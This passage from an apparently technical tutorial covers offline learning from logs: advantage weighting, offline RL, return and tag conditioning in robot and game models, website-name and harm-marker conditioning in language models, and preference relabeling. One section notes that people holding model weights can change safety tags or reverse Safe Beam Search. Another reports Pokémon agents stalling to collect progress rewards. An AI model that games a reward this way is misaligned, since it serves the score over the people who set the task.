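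Park and colleagues compared weighted cloning with a method that adjusts the policy's own actions toward higher predicted value, while a cloning term keeps them near the data. The second method matched or beat weighted cloning in 15 of 16 settings. On a simulated walker with varied but poor data, it scored 191 and weighted cloning scored 99, though both used the same value function. They advise against weighted cloning altogether. This advice may not apply to games with a short list of possible moves, since part of the advantage came from choosing continuous actions beyond those in the log.

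### Combining parts of different trajectories

A value function also allows a learner to combine the good parts of different trajectories, which researchers call stitching. Suppose that a log of another game contains three groups:

- 100 players leave their base by a bridge, attack as soon as they have crossed, and lose.
- 100 players leave the base by a tunnel, and 30 of them win.
- 20 players start at a river camp, arrive at the far end of the same bridge, wait for their teammates, and win.

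Nobody in the log crosses the bridge from the base and then waits, although this would win every time. Training only on the matches that were won teaches the learner to take the tunnel. One round of advantage weighting also favors the tunnel, because only 17 percent of the 120 players who reached the far end of the bridge won, compared with 30 percent of those who took the tunnel. But this round also teaches the policy to wait after crossing. If the learner then re-estimates the values for its improved policy, the bridge looks much better than the tunnel, and a second round of weighting teaches the policy to take the bridge.

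Full offline reinforcement learning repeats this process many times, or goes directly to the best value with the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $s'$ is the next situation. The value of waiting passes back from the river players' matches to the decision at the base. Models that simply take the return as an input tend not to make this connection. Stitching also requires that the log describes the situations well enough. If the river players had teammates nearby and the log did not record it, waiting might fail for everyone else.

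### Overrated actions

The maximum in this update includes actions that nobody in the log took. The network's value estimates for those actions are only guesses, and the maximum picks out the ones that are too high. Suppose ten unlogged actions are each worth 0.2, and the network's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 0.66 on average, enough to beat a logged action that is really worth 0.5. The update then passes the inflated value on to earlier situations. An agent that could try the action would soon correct the estimate, but an offline learner can't try it.

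Conservative methods deal with this by lowering the estimated value of actions that are rare in the data. Implicit Q-learning trains only on logged actions. It penalizes a situation's value estimate more for being too low than too high, which moves the estimate toward the value of the best logged action. Weighted cloning protects the policy similarly, because an action missing from the log has no record to weight.

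### When offline reinforcement learning beats cloning

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compared the two approaches in theory and in experiments. They consider tasks in which no trajectory can earn more than 1 in total, such as those with a single reward for success. Let $H$ be the effective length of the task, $|S|$ the number of situations and $N$ the number of logged steps. The number $C^*$ is the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a situation and action and how often they appear in the log. It equals 1 for perfect expert data. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfalls from the best possible return are at most

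$$\text{cloning: } \frac{(C^*-1)H}{2} + \frac{|S|H}{N} \qquad\quad \text{conservative offline RL: } \sqrt{\frac{C^*|S|H}{N}} + \frac{C^*|S|H}{N}$$

More data does not shrink the first term of the cloning bound. With 50 situations, a task length of 100 and a million steps, the bound for cloning is 0.005 on perfect data and 0.505 at $C^* = 1.01$. The bound for offline reinforcement learning is about 0.076 in both cases. These are only worst-case limits, but they show how much cloning relies on expert data.

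Kumar and colleagues found that offline reinforcement learning can do better under these conditions:

- Only a few situations are critical. A robot can approach an object in many ways but must grasp it precisely, and rewards show where precision matters.
- The task starts from different situations when the policy is used than it did in the data.
- The data is noisy but covers the situations that a good policy would visit. The shortfall can then grow with $\sqrt{H}$ instead of $H$, so the benefit is larger in long tasks. Filtered cloning does not share this improvement.
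- Good parts of different trajectories can be combined, and doing so takes more than one round of improvement.

With perfect expert data and no such structure, neither approach has an advantage. The experiments used CQL, a conservative method. The table gives success rates on three simulated robot tasks with equal amounts of data. The noisy data included failed attempts by a scripted expert.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL, expert data, untuned | CQL, expert data, tuned | CQL, noisy data |
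|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

Learning from mistakes helped far more here than seeing only expert behavior. Park and colleagues likewise found that data from noisier experts generally gave better policies when it covered more situations. The table also shows that CQL needed careful tuning, which Kumar and colleagues did without extra trial runs. On four tasks with human demonstrations of hand movements, the differences were small. Tuned CQL did clearly better on one, cloning did better on another, and the other two were practically ties. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that other studies, including the robomimic work of Mandlekar and colleagues, had favored cloning. People's mistakes may not cover the area around good behavior as evenly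 as scripted noise does.

### Pokémon battles

Grigsby, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested weighting on a large log of human play in the Metamon project, described in *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers*. The log came from Pokémon Showdown, a website where two players command teams of creatures and choose their moves at the same time. The site's replays show only what a spectator saw, so the researchers reconstructed each player's view by filling in the creatures' hidden details from statistics on popular choices. The resulting dataset has 475,000 battles between players of all levels in the four oldest versions of the game, or about 950,000 trajectories and 38 million steps.

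The models had 15, 50 and 200 million parameters and used the history of the battle so far to choose among up to nine actions. The reward was mostly for winning, with small additions for progress such as damage dealt. The main versions differed in how they used the estimated advantage $A$.

| Version | Weight of each logged action | Also pushed toward actions with high predicted value? |
|---|---|---|
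| Cloning | 1 | No |
| Exponential | $e^{0.5A}$, kept between 0.00001 and 50 | No |
| Binary | 1 if $A > 0$, otherwise 0 | No |
| Binary with values | 1 if $A > 0$, otherwise 0 | Yes |

All the weighted versions outperformed cloning at every model size when each played against the same small cloned model. Grigsby and colleagues found no meaningful differences among the weighted versions, even with a more extreme exponential weight, so using advantages at all mattered more than the choice of formula.

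A flaw in the data probably exaggerated the gain over cloning. Replays do not show a player's choice when it had no effect, for example because the creature was asleep. The researchers had filled these gaps with guesses from a weak early model, and the clones learned to copy them. After the researchers improved the guesses, a clone with 15 million parameters outperformed the original clone with 200 million, though it still ranked below the weighted models. The weighted models did not noticeably change, since they had already learned to ignore most of the bad guesses. Later results suggest an even smaller gap. In a ranking of the project's models on one set of teams, the weighted model with 200 million parameters had expected win rates of 25 to 39 percent across the four versions of the game, compared with 24 to 39 percent for the small clone trained on the improved guesses. Most opponents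 in that ranking were much stronger than either model, which may hide some of the difference.

Against people on the public ladder, the large weighted model had an estimated 41 to 58 percent chance of beating a randomly chosen player, depending on the version of the game. The researchers then added battles between their own models, using deliberately unusual teams so that the models could distinguish this data from human play. The final model, trained on five million trajectories, raised the estimate to 64 to 80 percent and ranked among the top 10 percent of active players. It used binary weights with a more accurate value function, which selected far fewer of the logged actions. This helped because most of the new data came from beginner or intermediate play.

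After training on two million extra battles against itself, with realistic teams, one model beat its predecessor about 60 percent of the time but did not improve consistently against people. Its replays suggested that it chose moves as if human opponents would play like its earlier self.

According to the project's online documentation (UT-Austin-RPL, *Metamon*), almost all later progress came from large and varied sets of battles between models. The team made play more random in some of these battles to better estimate the value of poor moves. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, March 2026) described the strongest agents as competitive with top human players but not superhuman. A combination of several models has since reached first place on the human ladder for the oldest version of the game. So human logs and weighting gave the project an intermediate player, but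 reaching the top took new battles between models.

As a side effect of the small progress rewards, the agents often kept healing their creatures in hopeless positions to delay defeat. The rewards had no term for how pleasant the agents were to play against, and Grigsby and colleagues admit that the constant healing can make them frustrating opponents.

### Records that are good in some ways and bad in others

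A single weight raises or lowers the influence of everything in a record together. Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*, instead estimate two advantages for each step of a robot's attempt: whether it made success more likely, and whether it brought the end of the task closer. Their method gives more weight to the first when success is in doubt and to the second when success is likely. The robots also collected new attempts during training. On three two-armed tasks, such as putting a marker in a pouch and zipping it, success rose from 36 to 60 percent, 44 to 78 percent, and 12 to 22 percent. Adding the second advantage also shortened successful runs on all three tasks. A version with only the first advantage beat a method that kept or dropped steps by a fixed threshold, but the two methods also handled human corrections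 differently, so this does not show that gradual weights are better.

*Ambient Diffusion Policy* (Wei, Pfaff and colleagues, 2026) separates the useful and harmful parts of a demonstration in another way. Its method applies to diffusion policies, which start from random noise and gradually turn it into a sequence of movements. During training, the model receives logged movements with noise added and learns to recover the originals. Heavy noise hides everything except the overall plan, so at that level the model learns where to go. With light noise the plan is already visible, and the model learns details such as how to grasp.

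The method uses trusted demonstrations at every noise level, but poor ones only at levels where they resemble the trusted ones. The model learns from a clumsy operator with the right plan only under heavy noise, and from a good grasp in the wrong task only under light noise. The minimum for heavy noise can be set at the lowest level where a classifier can no longer reliably distinguish noisy trusted movements from noisy poor ones.

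Wei and colleagues compared this with filtering, which here means training only on the trusted data, and with reweighting, which gives each dataset a single weight. The maze data had 50 smooth trajectories and 5,000 jerky ones. The sorting data had 50 correct demonstrations and 200 that put every block in the wrong bin. Lower roughness is better.

| Test | Filtering | Reweighting | Ambient Diffusion Policy |
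|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, success | 57.5% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Maze, roughness | 31.9 | 62.2 | 31.0 |
| Planning for a robot arm, success | 46.0% | 59.9% | 65.9% |
| Planning for a robot arm, roughness | 3.9 | 42.7 | 31.4 |
| Sorting blocks, success | 61.0% | 22.7% | 93.3% |

The sorting task shows most clearly why one weight is not enough. The reweighted policy placed 87 percent of the blocks in a bin, but only 26 percent of those were in the right one. The filtered policy almost always chose the right bin but placed only 62 percent of the blocks. Ambient Diffusion Policy learned from the wrong demonstrations how to handle blocks, but not where to put them.

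The team also tested real robots with poor data from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than 70 robot datasets. In a table-cleaning task with 50 trusted demonstrations, the robot completed 68.2 percent of the work with filtering. Reweighting added 2 to 3 points, and the best version of the new method added about 12 more. With that version, the robot also built block towers 33 percent taller than with reweighting. Each policy had only 20 trials, so these differences are less certain than those in simulation.

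None of these tests included weights based on the advantage of each action, so they do not show how the method compares with the exponential weight. The method also takes more compute to train than filtering, does not yet handle differences in what the robots observe, and sometimes needs a compute-intensive search for the right noise levels. Most importantly, someone still has to decide which demonstrations to trust.

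## Conditioning: training on everything with its quality as an input

Conditioning trains the model on every record in the log, with the record's quality score as an extra input. In a log of matches, for example, the model learns what players did in the matches they won and in those they lost, and a user who wants good play sets this input to "win". The training loss is still the cloning loss, so the method works with any model that can take another input.

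### Asking for a return

The simplest version, return-conditioned learning, uses the return of the trajectory as the score. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, define it by the loss

$$-\sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{D}} \sum_{t} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, G(\tau))$$

When the policy runs, the user supplies a target return. The target usually starts high and falls by the amount of each reward the policy collects, so it always refers to the return still to come. Decision Transformer, a well-known model of this kind, also takes the earlier part of the trajectory as input.

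Bayes' rule shows what this training produces with unlimited data.

1. For each situation $s$ and return $g$, the model learns $P(a \mid s, g)$. This is the share of demonstrators who took action $a$ among those who were in $s$ and finished with $g$.
2. Bayes' rule rewrites that share as
$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \bar\pi(a \mid s)\, \frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$
3. The fraction compares the chance of the requested return after action $a$ with its chance over all logged actions in $s$. An action becomes more common if it makes the requested return likelier than average.

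The formula for filtering has the same form, with the chance of keeping a record in place of the chance of the return. In the example log of the team game, asking the model for a win multiplies each action's share by its win rate and divides by the overall win rate. The model therefore helps $0.3 \times 0.6 / 0.51 = 35.3$ percent of the time, and all three shares equal those of the clone trained on the winning matches.

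### Where conditioning and filtering part ways

In this small example the model can store every share exactly, so the 49 lost matches don't affect how it plays when asked for a win. A real model also has to learn how to read the screen, move and aim, and it can learn these basics from lost matches too. A conditioned model learns them from all 100 matches, instead of the 51 that a filtered clone uses. Brandfonbrener and colleagues note that a model of limited complexity can use low-return trajectories to improve its predictions for high returns. Sharing one network across all returns can also hurt. If the return is only weakly related to any one action, the network may make almost no use of it and play like a plain clone whatever return the user asks for.

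On long tasks, conditioning can also use good parts of trajectories that filtering discards. Suppose a match has two rounds worth one point each. A filter that keeps only perfect matches drops every match in which the player lost the first round, even if they played the second perfectly. A model that conditions on the points still to come can use those perfect second rounds as examples of how to earn one more point. Unlike methods that use a value function, however, it generally cannot stitch parts of different trajectories into a better plan.

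### What the guarantee requires

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that, under three assumptions, the policy achieves roughly the return the user requests. The task has $H$ steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and $f(s)$ is the return the user requests in situation $s$.

- Return coverage: from every starting situation, at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the logged trajectories earns the requested return.
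- Near determinism: every action has one usual reward and one usual next situation, and something else happens with probability at most $\epsilon$. The starting situation can still be random.
- Consistency: the request falls by exactly the reward collected, so $f(s) = f(s') + r$.

The expected return $J$ of the policy then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)] - J \le \epsilon \left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right) H^2$$

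The left side is the gap between the return the user asked for and the return the policy earns. In a game without chance events, $\epsilon$ is zero and so is the bound. Asking for the best achievable return then gives the best policy, as long as some logged trajectories earned that much. With a little randomness ($\epsilon = 0.001$), ten steps and $\alpha = 0.1$, the gap is at most 1.2 points out of a possible 10. If only one trajectory in a hundred earned the requested return, the bound rises to 10.2 and guarantees nothing.

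Their simplest example of real harm has a single decision between two actions, which the demonstrators took equally often. One always pays 0.9. The other pays 1 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Suppose that a user asks for 1, the highest return in the log. Only the gamble ever paid 1, so its share is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 1$$

The policy always gambles and earns 0.1 on average, although it could earn 0.9 every time. Asking for 0.9 would fix this, but the user would have to know that 0.9 is the better request.

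Sometimes no request works. In another of their examples, adjusted to the same probability, 10 percent of demonstrators take an action that wins 90 percent of the time, and the rest take one that wins 10 percent of the time. The only possible requests are for a win or a loss. The two actions account for equally many wins, so requesting a win leads to each being chosen half of the time, for a win rate of 50 percent.

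### How much data a request needs

Even when luck plays no part, the log may have to be enormous. Another of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples can be described as a game of $H$ steps that starts with a choice between two rooms. In the better room, the right action earns 1 point per step, but the logged players take it only one time in ten. In the worse room, the right action earns half a point, and they take it half the time. After a wrong action in either room, a player earns no more points.

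In the better room, earning $k$ points takes $k$ right actions in a row, which has probability $0.1^k$. In the worse room, it takes $2k$ right actions, which has probability $0.5^{2k} = 0.25^k$. Requesting 3 points therefore makes the worse room more likely, because more players earned 3 points there. Only a request for more than $H/2$ points rules out the worse room, and at most about one logged trajectory in $10^{H/2}$ earns that much. In a 20-step game, a single example would require about ten billion trajectories.

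A method that estimates the value of each action separately would need far less data, since one visit in ten to the better room shows that the right action earns a full point. Return conditioning needs a single trajectory that contains the whole run of right actions. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that filtering by return needs data at a similar rate, so the problem comes from scoring whole trajectories, which both methods do.

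### Conditioning only on what the agent controls

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) proposes a remedy for the luck problem. In its gambling example, the demonstrators take three actions equally often. One always returns 1, and another returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5. A model asked for a return of 1 takes this gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17, however much data it trains on. This happens because the model imitates the trajectories that returned 1, which include the gamble's wins but not its losses.

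They prove exactly when a request is safe. Let $z$ be a goal that some logged trajectories achieved. With unlimited data, the model reliably achieves $z$ if and only if

$$P(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}) = P(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, z)$$

at every step. In words, knowing that a trajectory achieved the goal must not change the odds of how the environment responded to the agent's actions. "Won the bet" fails this test, and "placed the bet" passes it.

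Their method, ESPER, looks for goals that pass.

1. A network sorts the trajectories into groups. Training favors groups that help predict the agent's actions, and penalizes groups that help a second network predict how the environment responds.
2. Another network estimates the average return of each group.
3. The policy trains with this average as its input, in place of the trajectory's own return.

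The table shows each method's best average score, where 1 is the maximum. CQL is the conservative form of offline reinforcement learning that Kumar and colleagues also tested.

| Task | Return conditioning | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The number puzzle 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Paster and colleagues designed these tasks to involve chance, because most standard tests of offline reinforcement learning have little or none. Earlier good results for return conditioning are therefore weak evidence of how well it would work in games with dice, hidden cards or human opponents.

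In the team game, the ideal groups would be the three actions, with average returns of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9. A model asked for 0.9 would then use the map bug every time, whereas a model asked for a win still sometimes helps or pushes on, because those actions sometimes win too. Removing luck makes the request more effective, which is good only if winning is the right standard.

### Advantages in place of returns

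Researchers can also reduce the effect of luck by conditioning on an action's estimated advantage. The robotics company Physical Intelligence did this on a large scale for its model π∗0.6, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the training method, RECAP.

1. The robot attempts a task, and people label each attempt as a success or failure. An expert sometimes takes control to correct a mistake.
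2. A value network learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure.
3. The advantage of an action is the improvement in this prediction over the next 50 steps, minus the 50 steps spent.
4. If the advantage is above a threshold, the action gets the text "Advantage: positive" as an input, and otherwise "Advantage: negative". Expert corrections always count as positive.
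5. The policy trains on all the data with these tags, but 30 percent of the time the training leaves the tag out.

The robot then runs with the positive tag, and the process can repeat. Before these rounds, the model gets the same value and policy training on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The team set the threshold so that about 30 percent of this data counted as positive, and usually aimed for 40 percent of the robot's later attempts. They lowered this to 10 percent for folding T-shirts and shorts, where good demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow policy.

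Adding the robot's own attempts and the corrections more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on folding varied laundry and making espresso. Success reached about 90 percent or more on every task except the varied laundry. In a separate test, the team tried to remove one fault, folding a shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts without human corrections, the robot succeeded 97 percent of the time.

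These gains depended on new trials, so they do not show what conditioning can extract from a fixed log. A comparison on folding T-shirts and shorts is more informative because every method used the same robot data. RECAP produced far more successes per hour than advantage-weighted cloning, which succeeded fairly often but worked slowly. Amin and colleagues argue that weighting wastes too much data by giving many records almost no influence. But the weighted version started from a model that had never trained with advantage tags, so the two methods differed in more than the final stage.

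In theory, a yes-or-no tag again gives the same policy as a filter. With a threshold of zero, it matches the filter that keeps only actions with an above-average win rate. But because the model also trains without tags, the user can exaggerate the tag's effect. This is called guidance. For a tag $c$ and a strength $\kappa$, it aims at

$$\pi_\kappa(a \mid s) \propto \pi(a \mid s) \left( \frac{\pi(a \mid s, c)}{\pi(a \mid s)} \right)^{\kappa}$$

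At $\kappa = 1$ this is the ordinary tagged policy. The table shows it applied to the team game, with the match result as the tag.

| Request | Help | Push on alone | Map bug | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tag | 30.0% | 60.0% | 10.0% | 51.0% |
| Loss | 24.5% | 73.5% | 2.0% | 45.9% |
| Win | 35.3% | 47.1% | 17.6% | 55.9% |
| Win, guidance of 2 | 37.9% | 33.7% | 28.4% | 61.8% |
| Win, guidance of 5 | 26.4% | 6.9% | 66.7% | 78.6% |

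Stronger guidance has much the same effect as a lower temperature in weighting, but the user can change it without retraining the model.

### Tags for speed, quality and mistakes

A single positive tag cannot distinguish a slow, careful attempt from a fast, sloppy one. Physical Intelligence's next model used several tags. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, labeled each episode in three ways:

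- Speed: the length of the episode, rounded to the nearest 500 steps.
- Quality: a human rating from 1 to 5.
- Mistake: a human label for whether the robot made an error, such as missing a grasp, in the current segment.

Two of the tags describe the whole episode and one describes a segment. During training, the team left out all three tags 15 percent of the time and each one separately 5 percent of the time. To run the robot, they asked for a quality of 5, no mistake, and a length at the 15th percentile for the task, which is shorter than about 85 percent of the logged episodes. On tasks that need dexterity, they also used guidance of 1.3 to 2.2.

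The tags let the team train on failures, clumsy demonstrations and attempts by earlier models, including those that π∗0.6 made during its own training. The resulting general model matched π∗0.6's specialized versions on the tasks they shared, and completed more work per hour on the varied laundry and box tasks. A version without tags did worse on all of these tasks, mainly in speed. Some of the difference may come from guidance on the tags, which the untagged version could not use. When Ai and colleagues added lower-quality laundry data, tagged models kept improving while untagged ones could get worse.

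### Making the tag affect the action

A tag helps only if it is correct and the model uses it. In *ALIGN*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier robot models have problems with both. Those models set the tag by comparing an estimated continuous score with a threshold, so a small error near the threshold can flip the tag. They also supply the tag as text, which has to pass through the language part of the model before it can affect the robot's movement.

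ALIGN trains a classifier to predict the tag directly from two moments in a trajectory. The training pairs come from ordinary successful demonstrations, and a pair is positive if the second moment is more than 30 video frames after the first. To tag a logged action, the classifier compares the current moment with the one 50 frames earlier. If the robot has dropped something and started over, the two moments may look as if little or no time separates them, in which case the tag is negative. The policy receives the tag as a number that adjusts the calculation in every layer of the part that produces movements.

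For each of two real-robot tasks, the team mixed 100 ordinary demonstrations with 100 that contained deliberate failed tries and recoveries. The table gives success over 30 attempts.

| Method | Stacking bowls | Hanging a key |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, ordinary demonstrations only | 46.7% | 6.7% |
| Cloning, all demonstrations | 50.0% | 3.3% |
| Tags in the style of π∗0.6 | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| Best earlier tagging method | 56.7% | 33.3% |
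| ALIGN's classifier, tag as text | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| ALIGN's classifier, tag in every layer | 90.0% | 56.7% |

With so few attempts, the uncertainty is large. The 95 percent interval for hanging the key runs from 39 to 73 percent for ALIGN and from 19 to 51 percent for the best earlier method. ALIGN's classifier was modestly more accurate than the older tagging methods. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false positive tags, was 87.5 percent for the bowls and 89.9 percent for the key, compared with 82.5 and 88.5 percent for π∗0.6-style tags. The π∗0.6-style method used a fixed rule that marked 30 percent of frames as negative, while ALIGN's classifier marked 4 to 6 percent of the training frames as negative. Part of the gain may therefore come from a better cutoff.

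The evidence that models neglect text inputs is stronger. Wang and colleagues trained one policy on three tasks, with text specifying which task to do. The policy never unscrewed a bottle cap with text alone, but it succeeded 73.3 percent of the time when they also fed the task's identity into every layer. When they labeled the data with three levels of quality instead of two, success at hanging the key fell from 56.7 to 33.3 percent. They point out that their labels measure progress over time, so this test does not show how well a model could use accurate grades of quality.

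### Asking for more than the log contains

If a user asks for a higher return than any demonstrator earned, the numerator and denominator in Bayes' rule are both zero, and so is the coverage $\alpha$ in the guarantee. The log then contains no examples of what to do, and the policy depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. The policy may behave like the best demonstrators or do something none of them would have done.

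A reasonable target can also become impossible partway through. If a policy is given a target of two points in the two-round match and loses the first round, its target in the second round is still two, although only one point remains. No logged trajectory fits that target either.

The settings for π0.7 avoid obvious cases of this, because a quality of 5 and a length at the 15th percentile both occur in the data. The combination may still be rare for a difficult task, where the fastest attempts may not be the best.

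Strong guidance can cause a similar problem. In the team game the choice is only among the three logged actions, but a robot's movements vary continuously. Amin and colleagues found that high guidance can push movements toward the edge of what the model has learned and make them too aggressive. They therefore rely mainly on the threshold for the positive tag and use guidance of about 1.5 to 2.5 where it helps.

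### Tags in language model training

Web text seldom comes with a return or an advantage, but its source website is usually known. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the name of the source website in front of each document for the first 90 percent of training. The model had to predict only the document, not the name. For the last 10 percent, they used plain documents so that the model would also work without a name.

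Gao and colleagues trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens from DCLM, an already filtered collection, with website names added to the text. It averaged 56.7 percent on ten standard tests. The same model trained without website names averaged 55.7 percent after 160 billion tokens and needed 240 billion to reach 56.7. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once because of the cost, but found gains on three text collections and for models from 600 million to 8 billion parameters.

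The training data labeled each document with its website's name but didn't indicate which sites were good. Scrambled names also worked, which suggests that the main benefit came from knowing which documents belong together. A user can still exploit what the model has learned about a site by starting the prompt with its name. The table shows scores on two tests for different website names, with no worked examples in the prompt.

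| Website name before the prompt | Common-sense questions | Harder science questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 43.2% |
| A trivia site | 60.9% | 45.7% |
| 4chan | 53.6% | 41.1% |

Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's name also made toxic text several times less likely. When Gao and colleagues made up a suitable website name for each of the ten tests, the average score rose slightly, from 56.7 to 57.2 percent. A new name made of familiar words can resemble names in the data, so asking for one is safer than asking for a return far above any in the log.

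Language model developers can also tag harmful text directly. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages for harm and inserted a warning marker only into the unsafe ones, at random positions amounting to 5 percent of the text's length. The model learns to predict this marker, unlike a quality tag that the user supplies, so the marker's probability can serve as a warning while the model writes. Their procedure, Safe Beam Search, uses this probability in three steps.

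1. Extend several candidate texts by one token in various ways.
2. Calculate how likely the warning marker would be as the next token of each candidate, and discard the half with the highest probabilities.
3. Keep the most likely of the remaining candidates, and repeat.

The team further trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on harmless math problems, which often weakens safety training, and then gave them harmful requests. A model originally trained on raw web text complied with 38.8 percent of the requests. Training only on the safest text raised this to 43.8 percent. Adding rewritten versions of unsafe text, examples of refusals and moral lessons lowered it to 20.0 percent, and the full method, with markers and the search, lowered it to 8.4 percent.

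Maini and colleagues also report that the timing of the markers matters. A model trained with the markers only during fine-tuning complied with about 30 percent of harmful requests, compared with about 8 percent when they were present from the start. But the first model's training was otherwise standard, while the 8 percent figure appears to come from the full method, which also includes rewritten text and refusals. Those additions may therefore explain much of the difference.

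### When the tag is missing or changed

A common objection to conditioning is that the model still learns the bad behavior and can produce it when the tag is absent or different. The formula supports this objection. Suppose that demonstrators insult a teammate in 2 percent of cases and a judge tags every case correctly. An ideal model never insults anyone with the polite tag, insults someone 2 percent of the time with no tag, and always does so with the insulting tag. If the judge mistakenly tags one insult in ten as polite, the model insults someone about 0.2 percent of the time even with the polite tag. A plain clone would insult people 2 percent of the time, the same as the conditioned model with no tag, but users can easily get more insults from the conditioned model by giving it the insulting tag.

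Leaving tags out of some of the training does not solve this, though it does keep the model competent without a tag. When Gao and colleagues trained a model only on documents with website names and then tested it without the names, its score on the harder science questions fell from 42.7 to 28.8 percent. But if the untagged records are a random sample of the log, the model's untagged behavior is the same mixture that cloning would reproduce. A developer who wants good conduct by default could use only trusted records in the final, untagged stage, but that stage would then be a form of filtering and would need enough good data.

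The objection is more serious when users can change the tag. A company that runs a robot or chatbot on its own computers can set the tag itself and prevent users from changing it. But anyone who downloads a model's weights can choose a different tag. They can also turn off a procedure such as Safe Beam Search, or reverse it to keep the candidates with the highest probability of the warning marker.

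Whether tags are suitable also depends on the kind of bad behavior. A model that learned dangerous facts about biology under a warning tag would still have them, unlike O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. Similarly, in the team game, a model trained with a "map bug" tag would have learned where the ledge is, and a player with access to the tag could ask for it. Tags are better suited to clumsy or rude behavior, where a model can benefit from the rest of the record and one wrong request does limited harm.

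## Preference relabeling: turning logs into comparisons

Preference relabeling pairs logged records, marks one record in each pair as better, and trains on the comparisons. It doesn't require an absolute score for either record. The marks can come from a ranking of demonstrations, noise that researchers add to a policy, a model acting as judge, or users' replies in a conversation.

### Why comparing can be easier than scoring

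A strict referee might give two matches 3 and 4 points out of 10, while a lenient one gives them 7 and 8. Both score the second match higher, so recording only which match each referee prefers removes the difference in strictness.

People often compare items more reliably than they score them. Collecting comparisons can therefore be better than collecting scores, even though two scores contain at least as much information as a comparison calculated from them. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) found in a variety of tasks that single scores were often much noisier than single comparisons. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows that comparisons give more accurate estimates if their noise is sufficiently lower, assuming bell-shaped errors and an equal number of judgments of each kind. The threshold does not depend on how many items or judgments there are.

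Language models also seem to judge better when they compare two items than when they score each one directly. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) had models predict people's emotional reactions to news posts. Rankings built from five models' comparisons agreed with human ratings 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points more often than direct scores did. Using five models explains at most part of this gain, since two of them each came within 2 points of the combined result when comparing pairs on their own.

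Comparing every pair of records takes many judgments, since 100 records form 4,950 pairs. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) recommends combining ratings, which take less effort and give a rough order, with comparisons among the top items, which ratings separate poorly. A comparison also does not show whether either record is good. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), on judging computer-generated gestures, points out that a poor method can clearly beat a very poor one.

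### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each record $\tau$ a reward $r(\tau)$ and assumes that a judge prefers record $A$ to record $B$ with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent, and a gap of 2 gives 88 percent. The Elo formula for chess ratings is the same with different units. To fit the rewards, a network minimizes

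$$-\sum_{(\tau_w, \tau_l)} \log \sigma\big(r(\tau_w) - r(\tau_l)\big)$$

over all pairs, where $\tau_w$ is the preferred record and $\tau_l$ the other. Only differences matter, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing. The model also assumes that all judges apply the same standard, apart from random error.

The example log of the team game has 51 wins and 49 losses, which form 2,499 pairs of a win and a loss. Suppose the win counts as better in each pair and the reward depends only on the player's action. In 648 pairs, a player who helped won and one who pushed on alone lost. The reverse happened in 288, so helping is preferred in 69 percent of the pairs that compare the two actions. The best-fitting rewards are the logarithms of each action's odds of winning: 0.41 for helping, −0.41 for pushing on and 2.20 for using the map bug.

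If a referee instead ranks every match with the bug below every match without it, no finite reward minimizes the loss, because lowering the bug's reward always reduces the loss further. In practice, a small penalty on rewards of large magnitude keeps them finite.

### Two routes from comparisons to a policy

The first route trains a reward model on the pairs, then uses reinforcement learning to find a policy that earns high reward, usually with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy such as the clone. The reward model can score new behavior, including the learner's own attempts. But the learner may find behavior that the reward model scores too highly, and someone then has to collect new comparisons to correct the reward model.

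The second route, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model. Its loss follows in three steps.

1. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy for a reward $r$ is $\pi(a) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}/Z$. This is the exponential formula from advantage weighting, with the reward in place of the advantage.
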